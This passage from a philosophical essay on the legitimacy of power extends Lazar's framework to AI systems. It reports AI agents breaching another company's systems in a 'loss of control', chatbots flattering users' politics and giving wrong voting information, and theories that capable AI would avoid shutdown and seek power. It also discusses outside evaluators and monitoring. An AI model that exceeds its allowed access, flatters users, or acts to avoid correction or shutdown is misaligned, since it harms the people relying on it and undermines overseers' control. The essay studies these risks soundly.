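We can sometimes tell these possibilities apart by changing the example. If some feature of the coach's position answers the objection, removing that feature should bring the objection back, even if she coaches as well as before. If her good results merely outweigh the objection, she should still look for a less objectionable way to get them. If there was never an objection, neither will be true.

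### Coaches, parents and teachers

Suppose the players are adults in an amateur league who can join another team next week. The coach's orders cover only basketball, and the club's members can replace her. A second coach, equally kind and skilful, runs a national squad. She alone picks players for the Olympics, nobody reviews her choices, and a player who leaves gives up what she has trained for since she was nine.

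The second coach's players have a reason to want a selection panel, but the amateurs hardly need one. So the amateurs' ability to leave easily and control their coach seems to remove an objection that would otherwise apply. Kolodny would call such features tempering factors.

The national players also have good reason to worry about abuse. *Sexual Violence and the Coach–Athlete Relationship*, a review of research on sport, reports that most of the studies it covers mention power between coaches and athletes, but none explicitly defines it. The review distinguishes a coach's personal power from the organization's, which helps explain what people in a sport come to regard as normal. If everyone at a club thinks it normal for a coach to see players alone at night, a player will find it harder to complain. It is therefore risky to call a coach's power innocent without asking what limits it.

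Parents have much more power than coaches, and small children cannot leave. Even so, the philosopher of education Patricia White seems to go too far when she says that exercising power is always objectionable and regrettable. In *Social Power and Education*, Tanabe (1998) gives the counterexample of a mother who makes her sick child take his medicine. Tanabe thinks White was misled by Lukes's early definition of power, under which all power goes against somebody's interests.

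This shows that the mother's power can be good for her child, but Lazar's objections were not about harm. A better reply is that a three-year-old cannot yet run his own life. Somebody has to decide whether he takes the medicine, and no arrangement would make him independent of everyone. It seems acceptable for his mother to have some power over him, though there would be a serious objection if nobody could step in when she hit him.

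By fifteen, he can understand what the medicine does and may have reasons for refusing it. If the illness is serious enough, his mother may still be right to insist. But now she is overriding a claim he didn't have at three, and she owes him an explanation and a hearing.

Wartenberg's "transformative" power, which aims to empower the people subject to it, is supposed to prepare the boy for this change. Tanabe distinguishes it from ordinary paternalism. A doctor can keep a patient alive for years without teaching him medicine, but a teacher tries to bring her pupils to the point where they no longer need her. Tanabe finds this idea in the feminist philosopher Eleanor Kuykendall, who thought a mother's power over her child could in time become mutual.

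A teacher's power is more acceptable because she is trying to end the need for it. But some of her power does not serve this aim. Tanabe points out that a teacher who grades class participation rarely has to threaten pupils to make them speak in turn. Her grades matter because university admissions officers rely on them. They also affect how pupils see themselves, so a boy who thinks of himself as "only a 'C' student" may never apply to a prestigious university. Even if she wants to empower him, he has reason to want consistent marking and a way to challenge an unfair grade.

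People can also use the aim of transformation as an excuse. John Stuart Mill, who deplored his legal power over his wife, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided the end was their improvement. He had spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Anyone at the pool can see when a child's swimming lessons have worked, but in India the British would decide when their subjects had improved enough, and they would lose a great deal by deciding that they had.

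In *Power Transformers*, a reply to Tanabe, Bingham (1998) suspects that teachers may call their power good so they can keep it without guilt. Bingham sees a better reason to describe benevolence as a form of power, because people can then ask whether they should resist it. In June 1976, twenty thousand schoolchildren in Soweto marched against a government decree requiring secondary schools to teach partly in Afrikaans. Bingham suggests that one might call the policy benevolent, since many of the pupils' future employers would speak Afrikaans.

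That description of the apartheid government's policy is generous. Even if the lessons would have raised every pupil's wages, the pupils would still have had a complaint, because a government their parents could not vote for had decided what language they would learn in.

### Who sets the shared terms

This complaint falls under Lazar's third objection, which is based on collective self-determination. A group governs itself only if its members set the terms on which they live together. If somebody has the power to set those terms, and that power does not in some sense express the group's will, the members have a presumptive objection to it.

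The objection from self-determination is close to the objection from equality, but Lazar separates them. Equality requires that everyone have an equal opportunity to shape the shared terms, whether or not they use it, while self-determination requires that enough people actually do shape them. If every adult in a fishing village may vote at a monthly meeting but nobody ever goes, the harbour clerk ends up writing all the rules. The villagers are still equals, and any of them could turn up and change the rules, but it would be odd to say that the village governs itself.

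The villagers alone are to blame for this. Their complaint would be more serious if a city of a million people absorbed the village and set its rules by majority vote. Each villager would have one vote, like everyone else in the city, but the village would no longer control its own harbour. If the villagers lost every vote, they might also have a complaint as individuals. Pansardi and Bindi cite the political theorist Mark Haugaard's view that an election leaves a permanent minority dominated.

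The city's residents could reply that governing the harbour is part of governing themselves. The objection does not establish which group is entitled to decide, and a theory of self-determination would have to establish this before it could settle the dispute.

It is also unclear what a group's will is when its members disagree. If 300 villagers want a car park and 280 don't, the village has no single will about it. Probably the most sensible view is that a decision expresses the group's will if the members control the procedure that produced it. The 280 then can't object that the decision goes against the group's will, though they may have other objections. In *Algorithms and the justification of power*, a report on a seminar by Lazar, MacInnes remarks that collective self-determination often conflicts with individual freedom, and worries about groups that force individuals to conform.

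Not everyone whose decisions affect a village needs its permission; a baker, for example, can stop making rye bread without it. Lazar says that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to govern it come from them. By this standard, the people who run a harbour that employs half the village would need the villagers' authorization, but a baker probably wouldn't.

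### Three standards

Lazar thinks power over others must meet three standards to fully resolve the objections from freedom, equality and self-determination. Substantive justification requires that people use power for justified ends. Procedural legitimacy requires that they follow proper procedures and limits when using it. Proper authority requires that the people who use it be entitled to do so.

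A scandal in Illinois shows that someone can be entitled to a power and still use it wrongly. When Barack Obama became president, state law required Governor Rod Blagojevich to appoint someone to serve the rest of Obama's Senate term. As Dorsey (2025) recounts in *Abuse of Power*, investigators said that Blagojevich tried to sell the seat to the highest bidder, and the state legislature impeached him. Blagojevich was the right person to make the appointment, but selling the seat would have been the wrong way to choose a senator, even if the highest bidder had also been the best possible one.

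Procedural limits mainly answer the objections from freedom and equality. Proper authority answers the objection from self-determination and part of the objection from equality, since people are not equals if a few of them can make everyone's rules without being asked to. Good ends answer none of these objections, but power must still serve them to be acceptable, because a fairly elected council that follows every procedure might decide to demolish the homes of people it dislikes.

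Lazar borrows from the rule of law to explain how power should be exercised. Suppose an officer decides who gets the next council flat, and Farah's family has applied. The officer has to be consistent, giving the same answer to families with the same needs and the same time on the waiting list. He also has to give his reasons in terms Farah can understand, so that she knows whether he thought her income was too high or misread her form. Due process requires him to hear her evidence before he decides. If she thinks he got it wrong, she can contest the decision before somebody else. Someone also reviews his work over time and can dismiss him if he keeps breaking the rules.

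Each of these requirements does something the others do not. An officer could consistently turn down every family with a foreign surname and give that as his reason. An appeal might get Farah her flat, but without review the officer could do the same to the next family, who may not know how to appeal.

Together the limits answer the objection from freedom by making Farah depend much less on what the officer happens to want. Lazar explains that they answer the objection from equality because, by limiting those who individually have power over us, we make sure that we collectively have power over them. This works only if the public really controls the limits, so whether power is exercised acceptably depends partly on who holds it. If the officer's friends hear the appeals, for example, Farah is subject to the discretion of several people instead of one.

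Lazar demands all this mainly of people who govern, not of everyone who has power. Governing involves making and enforcing rules for others. A coach can choose her starting five without a hearing, though she should probably hold one before she throws a player off the team.

Meeting all three standards may not completely resolve the objections. Suppose a tribunal fairly evicts a tenant who has not paid her rent for a year. She has lost no liberty under Lazar's definition, because the interference was not wrongful. Someone who thinks that any interference reduces freedom will say that she has lost some, though justifiably. On that view, the objection from freedom still applies to an eviction that meets the standards, but something outweighs it.

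### Contact tracing

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials hoped to use smartphones to find people who had been near an infected person before that person showed symptoms, including strangers on a bus. Lazar says this seemed likely to work best if the phones' records were combined with human contact tracers' work. But that would have created a central database of who had been close to whom, which would have reduced privacy somewhat.

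A contact-tracing app could work properly on both Android phones and iPhones only if it used a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed for the purpose. The companies chose a decentralized design, in which each phone kept its own record of the codes it received from nearby phones and warned its owner if one of those codes belonged to somebody who later reported an infection. The health authorities got no list of contacts, so the system could not help their tracers.

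This choice was defensible by Lazar's first standard. A government could misuse a database of everyone's contacts long after the pandemic, and people who feared this might have refused to install the app. But better tracing might have saved lives. Lazar deliberately leaves open whether the companies weighed privacy and public health correctly.

They did less well on procedure. The companies gave everyone the same design and explained how it worked, but a country that disagreed had nowhere to appeal. When the French government asked Apple in 2020 to relax its limits on Bluetooth so that a centralized app would work better, Apple did not. French voters had no way to remove Apple's executives, though they could dismiss their own ministers over the pandemic.

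Lazar mainly objects to who had the authority to decide. He finds it deeply counterintuitive that two companies, rather than the public health authorities of liberal democracies, should have been entitled to make this trade-off for everyone. If a parliament had debated and chosen the same design, the phones and the infections would have been the same. People who wanted better tracing would have lost a vote, but a company would not have decided for them.

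The companies could reply that they were only deciding what their own products would do. A programmer who refuses to help build a surveillance system does not govern anybody by refusing. The reply would be good coming from a small phone maker, because a health ministry could work with a different one, but it is weaker coming from two companies whose software runs nearly all the world's smartphones.

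A more troubling reply is that many governments are not democratic. If Google and Apple had let every health ministry choose, some governments would have learned which dissidents had been meeting. The companies could perhaps have offered a centralized version only to democracies, but then they would have been deciding which countries count as democracies. So although they were the wrong ones to make this decision, they may not have been able to avoid making one like it.

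### Consent

Consent justifies a good deal of power over others. A surgeon may cut open a patient who has asked for the operation, and a man's friend may keep the key to his drinks cabinet overnight at his request. In most democracies nobody had to install a contact-tracing app, so everyone who used the protocol might seem to have agreed to it.

The patient and the drinker could both have refused and lost little except the benefit they were after. The cannery worker's consent counts for less, because no one else in town was hiring. His signature on the contract shows that he preferred the job to moving away, not that he accepts the owner's power to dismiss him. The owner could have got the same signature on much worse terms.

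People also need to be able to withdraw their consent. Even if a poor islander in Hare's example willingly becomes a slave, his earlier consent hardly answers his objection ten years later, when he wants to leave and his owner won't let him.

Lazar considered a version of the argument from consent that defends the companies whose algorithms run online platforms. The argument is that people who dislike how a platform treats them can stop using it. According to MacInnes, Lazar replied that these platforms have become so essential to daily life that staying away is no longer a reasonable option for most people, and that those who do stay away still live in a society the platforms affect. Someone who has never used Twitter, for example, may find that it has made the people around her more polarized.

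The second reply is stronger because it would apply even if leaving were easy. A platform's users can consent to its power over themselves, but not for everybody else. Likewise, the striking bus drivers could not consent for the passengers whose fares went up.

Lazar was unconvinced by the view that competition would help because unhappy users could move to a better platform. He said that if a company's bad conduct is acceptable only because other companies behave better, the bad company is in effect relying on the better ones to excuse its conduct.

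This seems only half right. The fact that people can easily leave can answer an objection to someone's having power over them, but it doesn't justify how he uses that power. Suppose nine landlords in a town let their tenants go to a tribunal and the tenth does not. He tells his tenants that they can always rent from one of the others. If that is true and moving is cheap, they are less in his power than Paula is in her landlord's. But if he evicts a family out of spite, he can't excuse it by saying that the other landlords would have treated them decently.

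### Competence

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of authority, most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), that does not depend on consent. He argued that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second will better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by following the first person's directives than by deciding for himself.

Suppose Omar has a chronic illness. His doctor picks the right treatment 90% of the time, and he would pick it 70% of the time. If he follows her advice only when he agrees with it, he will do what he would have done anyway and be right 70% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, he has to follow her even when he disagrees, unless he has some way to spot her mistakes. Raz concludes that a legitimate directive should replace a person's own judgment about the reasons it covers, rather than being added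 to those reasons as one more.

This explains several of the earlier cases well. A three-year-old's own interest in getting well is better served if his mother decides about the medicine. A swimming teacher has authority while she knows better than the child when he is ready for the deep end, and she loses it as he learns. On Raz's account, the same body can also have more authority over some people than over others. An expert on drugs may have less reason than Omar to defer to the government about which ones are safe.

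But the account seems to let competence alone give one person power over another. Imagine that Ruth's neighbour is a brilliant investor, and that she would retire with twice as much money if she did whatever he told her. It does not follow that he may order her to sell her shares. She may be foolish to ignore him, but she does not wrong him by doing so. The philosopher David Estlund objected to inferring authority from expertise by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Stephen Darwall similarly argued that someone can have excellent reasons to follow an expert's instructions without being answerable to the expert if she ignores them.

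*Grounds of Classroom Authority* (2004) holds that pupils will see a teacher's authority as non-coercive to the extent that they credit her with moral authority as well as knowledge. They are likely to do so if she respects them and cares about them equally. This claim is about how pupils see their teachers, so it cannot show which teachers have legitimate authority.

Raz can reply with a second condition, that authority is legitimate only over matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for Ruth than she would, but the choice is hers, even if she chooses badly. Many people would say that what to do with her savings is also hers to decide.

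Raz could add that his account concerns whose directives people should follow, not who may force them to. This limit makes the account more plausible, but less useful for justifying power over others. Even if Ruth ought to follow her neighbour's advice, the neighbour would need further justification for freezing her bank account until she did.

The second condition is harder to apply to decisions that people have to make together. Suppose the island council's eight members plan roads better than the other islanders would. No islander can plan the roads alone, so the choice is between letting the council decide and letting everyone decide. One could extend Raz's condition to groups and say that deciding together is sometimes more important for the islanders than getting the best roads. Competence alone would then not be enough to justify the council's power, but only because the extended condition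 includes something very like Lazar's objection from self-determination.

How much competence matters would then depend on the decision. In a flood, the islanders should probably do what the best engineer says. They have a much stronger claim to decide for themselves what their schools teach, partly because they disagree about what counts as teaching it well.

People can also choose someone for her competence. If a health ministry had asked the engineers at Google and Apple to design the contact-tracing protocol because they understood phones best, their expertise would have been the same. But the ministry could have rejected their design, and voters who disliked the result could have blamed a minister.

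## Power exercised over people through AI systems

Google and Apple could set the terms of contact tracing because health ministries needed software that only those two companies could provide. Lazar thinks people exercise a growing share of their power over others through software in this way. He calls these systems "Automatic Authorities", meaning automated systems used to exercise power by substantially determining what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. The term covers simple systems too, since a statistical formula raises much the same questions as a large neural network if a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan.

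Lazar thinks the matter is urgent because this power has grown quickly and the people subject to it never authorized it. At the seminar MacInnes describes, Lazar argued that "never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority".

### What automation changes

Officials affect people's interests when they use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa or bail. Other systems change people's options. If a driver misses a payment on a leased car, the lender's software can disable the car until she pays. Search engines, social media feeds and chatbots affect what people believe. During the pandemic, the platforms mostly wanted to lead people to reliable health information, but they still had to choose what to put first and what to leave out, and Lazar thinks they had no neutral way to choose.

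The leased car shows how automation can increase the degree, scope and concentration of power together. Suppose that losing the car for a month would cost the driver £500. When the lender had to send someone to collect it, she lost it after only 30% of missed payments, but the software never fails to act. Her expected loss from missing a payment used to be:

0.3 × £500 = £150

The expected penalty is now the full £500. Under the old system, the lender would have needed a penalty of about £1,670 to frighten her as much. Lazar argues more generally that a more certain penalty affects people's decisions just as a more severe one does.

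The lender's power grows in scope if the same software can also limit where or when the borrower drives, which used to be up to her. The power is also more concentrated, because one executive could now stop 100,000 cars in an evening, which would once have taken many tow trucks.

The driver also loses the chance to break the rule for a good reason. If her son has an asthma attack the day after a missed payment, she can't drive him to hospital and argue with the lender later. Lazar uses the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term "technological management" for control that makes unwanted behaviour impossible instead of punishing it. Such control is sometimes an improvement. For example, Meta put a four-foot boundary around each avatar in its virtual world Horizon to stop users from groping other people's avatars. But designers have to build the right exceptions into the software in advance,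 because nobody can make one on the spot.

Lazar's example of concentrated power is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Before such programs existed, anyone who wanted to influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions had to go through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could do it by choosing a definition of fairness, for instance by deciding whether a given score should mean the same risk for every racial group or whether mistakes should be equally common in each.

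Automation can also make power less arbitrary. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms reduce domination because they leave less to officials' discretion and aren't affected by hunger or pride. A defendant would have good reason to prefer a formula to a judge who is harsher when hungry. But a mistake in the formula will affect every court that uses it, while a bad-tempered judge affects only one courtroom.

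### Who has the power when a system decides

Lazar offers a rough test for whether an AI system has power itself or is only a tool. By this test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent.

Suppose a county buys a scoring rule for bail. A defendant gets two points for having missed a court date and one for being under 25, and judges normally detain anyone with four points or more. A 22-year-old who has missed one court date gets three points and goes home. If the company that sells the rule decides that being under 25 should count for two points, he gets four and goes to jail.

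The scoring rule affects him a great deal, but it fails the rest of the test for having power over him, because it can only add up the points it is given and people control it. The company, which sets the points, has power over him. So do the county, which chose the rule and could drop it, and the judge, who may ignore the score. How much power each has depends on what they do in practice. If the judge has three minutes per case and never departs from the score, most of the power has passed to the company and the county.

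An AI agent is harder to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI announced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A letting agency might have one answer enquiries and decide who gets to view a flat. The agent could then substantially affect people who need somewhere to live. It could also do otherwise in a sense that the scoring rule cannot, because nobody would have written down in advance how it should treat each applicant.

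Whether the AI agent is under effective control depends on how closely the agency supervises it. If a manager reads every refusal before it goes out, she has the power and the agent is her tool. But if the agent turns down 400 people a week and she checks ten of them, someone refused for a silly reason has only a 1 in 40 chance that she will see his case. She could switch the agent off, but she does not control what it does to him.

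Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. This is hard to reconcile with his third condition, since OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain or withdraw these models. The condition makes more sense if it applies to particular decisions. A prison governor can dismiss a guard, but a prisoner alone with that guard is still in the guard's power. In the same way, ChatGPT could have some power over a user during a conversation, while OpenAI has power over all ChatGPT users because OpenAI decides how the model generally behaves.

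Companies can also lose control of their AI systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI may dispute that number, but the breach alone shows that a company can have the right to stop its agents without controlling what they do.

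Sparks and Jayaram would object that algorithms have no wills and so cannot dominate anyone. This seems right about the scoring rule but less convincing about an agent that pursues a goal and finds its own ways around obstacles. Lazar points out that a system could have the sort of agency that power requires without being conscious or morally responsible. The objection also does little to reassure people who are subject to someone else through the algorithm. Sparks and Jayaram themselves say that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, because otherwise the algorithm may just transmit its creators' will.

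### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users. With that many, even a slight influence on each could matter, as it did for the man who could switch one opposing voter in 250. The American midterm elections of November 2026 provide some evidence of how much power chatbots give anyone over political beliefs.

Most Americans did not ask them about the elections. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in September, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 10% to decide who to vote for, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) gives lower figures, perhaps because Pew asked what people were doing in October and not what they planned to do. Only 8% were using chatbots for election information,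 and 40% of those wanted suggestions about how to vote:

0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032

That is about 3% of adults, more than enough to decide a close race if the suggestions change people's votes and mostly favour one side. The surveys don't show that either happened.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. In response to one Michigan voter's question, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface, though the nonprofit says it got comparable results from the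 ordinary website.

A voter who misses the deadline because of Claude has lost an important option. But nobody at Anthropic wanted her to miss it, so this is no more an exercise of power than the almsgiver's robbery. Her case does show how much a company could do to people who trust its chatbot if it wanted to mislead them.

Most chatbots are not supposed to tell people how to vote. NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to choose. All five declined at first, but when the reporters said they were in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates to consider. Yale researchers found something similar when they let about 2,500 regular chatbot users ask about the elections in their own way. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic newspaper report on the study, *دراسة أميركية*, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations in which users had shared their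 political views, and Claude did so in 40%.

A Princeton group got a very different result when it sent fixed questions through 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts just before the election. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained outright recommendations. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Princeton questions mentioned a single priority, such as the cost of living, while the Yale participants could explain themselves and press for an answer.

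The Princeton group also compared answers with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, and because it ran in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, it looks more like flattery than a campaign for one side. It is not evidence that OpenAI was trying to decide who won, though it may still trouble someone who worries that people are losing the ability to hear the other side.

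Better evidence of OpenAI's power came a week after the vote. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into the product. Afterwards, none did. When participants asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the election was over or because the questions were in the past tense. But OpenAI had chosen an information source for a huge number of voters at once, without needing anyone's permission. It seems to have chosen well, and the answers that cited Democracy Works almost never picked a candidate, but Lazar would still ask why OpenAI was entitled to make that choice.

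OpenAI does not fully control these answers either. When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that the *Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the site, but whoever it was had found a way to influence ChatGPT's users without the users, or presumably OpenAI, noticing.

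### More power to, and the option to leave

Someone could accept all this and still think that AI has mostly given ordinary people more power. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain her lease and help her write to a tribunal. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), Professor Beth Simone Noveck suggests that voters use AI to question their own views on ballot measures.

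Lazar accepts much of this. He thinks language models could greatly empower people who cannot pay for professional advice, though he observes that AI has so far done most for people who were already well off. However, a person can gain power to do something and still be in someone else's power. The tenant is better able to deal with her landlord, but she now relies on a chatbot whose answers she may not be able to check. Only 20% of respondents to an AP-NORC survey thought it was easy to verify whether information from AI was accurate.

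A chatbot user can try another chatbot. David Rand, who studies persuasion at Cornell, recommends asking several models the same question and comparing their answers. Switching is easy, and companies compete for users. CTV News reports that OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had reportedly expected, after facing more competition. On Kolodny's account, a chatbot company's power over its users is less objectionable than a landlord's power over a tenant, because the users can leave easily and the tenant would have to move house.

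This has limits. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined, so most users evidently weren't comparing answers. A user who leaves also gives up an assistant that remembers her. Comparing answers won't help where the chatbots share a weakness, as four of the five did when NPR's reporters claimed to be in a hurry.

Many of the people subject to AI systems are not their users. A defendant does not choose the county's scoring rule, nor does an applicant for a flat choose the letting agency's AI agent. The county and the agency are the customers, and they can switch suppliers. If anything, competition gives suppliers a reason to please these customers rather than the people whose cases the software decides.

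### Outside evaluators

AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their work from inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It has therefore given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

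Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

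OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

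In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that they did not get it (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She points out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it without OpenAI's advance approval. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

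In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. The terms he quotes are better than the access. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

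These arrangements help most with Lazar's first standard, that power serve justified ends, because evaluators may discover that a model is dangerous before it hurts anyone. They help less with procedural legitimacy. METR and Apollo provide a kind of review, but neither can dismiss an executive or hear an appeal from someone a model has treated badly. The assessments at OpenAI cover deception, sabotage and similar dangers, but not which sources ChatGPT cites before an election. The Princeton group studied those citations from outside the company, using volunteers and a browser extension.

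The companies do worst on proper authority. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Lazar would probably not be satisfied even if someone else chose them. He says that consulting the people a system affects is important but not enough while the company makes the final decision, and he would prefer those people to make it through democratic institutions. The same applies to consulting experts. Both companies link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. This pledge to a government is a step towards public authority, but the companies still settle most of the terms.

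### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic has also written about illegitimate power in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes how it wants them to think and behave. It points out that people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and employees. It warns that advanced AI could do the work of those others, so that their refusal would no longer be a check. The bus drivers' strike, for example, would have failed against a company with driverless buses.

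Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gain it by a process widely recognized as fair, whether it remains subject to real checks, and whether they use it openly. These criteria are close to Lazar's second and third standards. They require more than good intentions, so a coup by benevolent experts would fail all three criteria.

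But the criteria are meant for other people's power grabs and for extreme misconduct by Anthropic. They don't justify Anthropic's authority to decide how a model with so many users discusses politics, or what it refuses to do. Anthropic wrote the document and can revise it, while a user who dislikes it can only complain or leave.

Under Lazar's test, the more reliably Claude would keep the promise to refuse even Anthropic, the stronger the case that Claude has power of its own, because Anthropic has less effective control over it. This matters little for now, because Anthropic can still retrain Claude. But that also means Claude's refusal protects people from Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

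## Whether more capable AI would have power over humanity

Anthropic can still retrain Claude if Claude does something the company dislikes. Some researchers worry that nobody could retrain or switch off future systems that are better than people at planning, persuasion and most other things. They often warn that such systems would "seek power", which could mean power to do things or power over people. An AI might become able to do far more than any person without being in a position to control anyone.

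### A measure with nobody else in it

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the worry into six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how the world works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking and persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
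3. It will be much harder to build ones with safe objectives than ones that only look attractive to use.
4. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power over humans, with very large effects.
5. Together they will permanently disempower nearly everyone.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

The fourth claim is about power over humans, but Carlsmith defines power as roughly whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". This is a definition of power to, so money, energy and computers all count, whether or not anyone else is affected. He adds that we can think of this power as the number of options an agent has, and that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name for what AI systems would do.

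OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders got a reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned to control the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith offers this as a simple case of agents learning that resources are useful. Locking a ramp in place is an exercise of "power to", but it also affects the other team, which might otherwise have used the ramp.

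Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking with the failure of an AI system that runs the electricity grid for two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. Carlsmith thinks this is much less dangerous, because the system does not try to gain more power or to stop people from correcting it. But it still has a good deal of power over the people of town B, whom it leaves without electricity. An AI could therefore have power over people without seeking it, as Mill did over his wife.

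Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already given a mathematical measure of power to. They define an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average, across all the goals it might have. Suppose a robot can go to any of *n* rooms and stay there for good. Its goal gives each room a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and it picks the room with the highest value. The chance that every room is worth less than *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the average value of the best room is:

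1 − ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

The robot's power is therefore 1/2 if it can reach only one room, 2/3 if it can reach two and 3/4 if it can reach three.

Suppose someone might switch the robot off, and that being off is a fourth outcome with its own random value. Being off will be the best of the four for only a quarter of possible goals. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that in many environments, avoiding shutdown is best for an agent under most goals. In their proof, they take any goal that favours being off and swap the value of being off with the value of a room, which gives a goal that favours that room. Since there are several rooms and only one way to be off, at least as many goals favour staying on as favour being off.

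These calculations don't include anyone else, so the robot's power would be 3/4 whether or not other people were in the house. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care about the long run would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers others.

The measure also gives some odd results when the agent is alone. In one example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and going north-east to one with 2/3, yet going north is best for only a third of goals. For the others it is a detour, so an agent with one of those goals has no reason to choose the position with more power. In another example, an agent could reach five lasting outcomes, but two of them require finding a single right action among an astronomical number. The measure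 gives the agent a power of 5/6, as if it knew which actions to take. If the agent can find only the other three outcomes, 3/4 is more realistic. Turner and colleagues compare this with a lottery, where some ticket would win but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win.

### Whether an AI would want it

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we could predict about an AI if we knew nothing about its goals except that it pursues them rationally. Imagine that one key ring opens rooms 1 and 2, and another opens rooms 1, 2 and 3. A robot with random goals has one chance in three of liking room 3 best, and then it takes the larger ring. Otherwise both rings are equally good and it may as well toss a coin. The chance that it takes the larger ring is:

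1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

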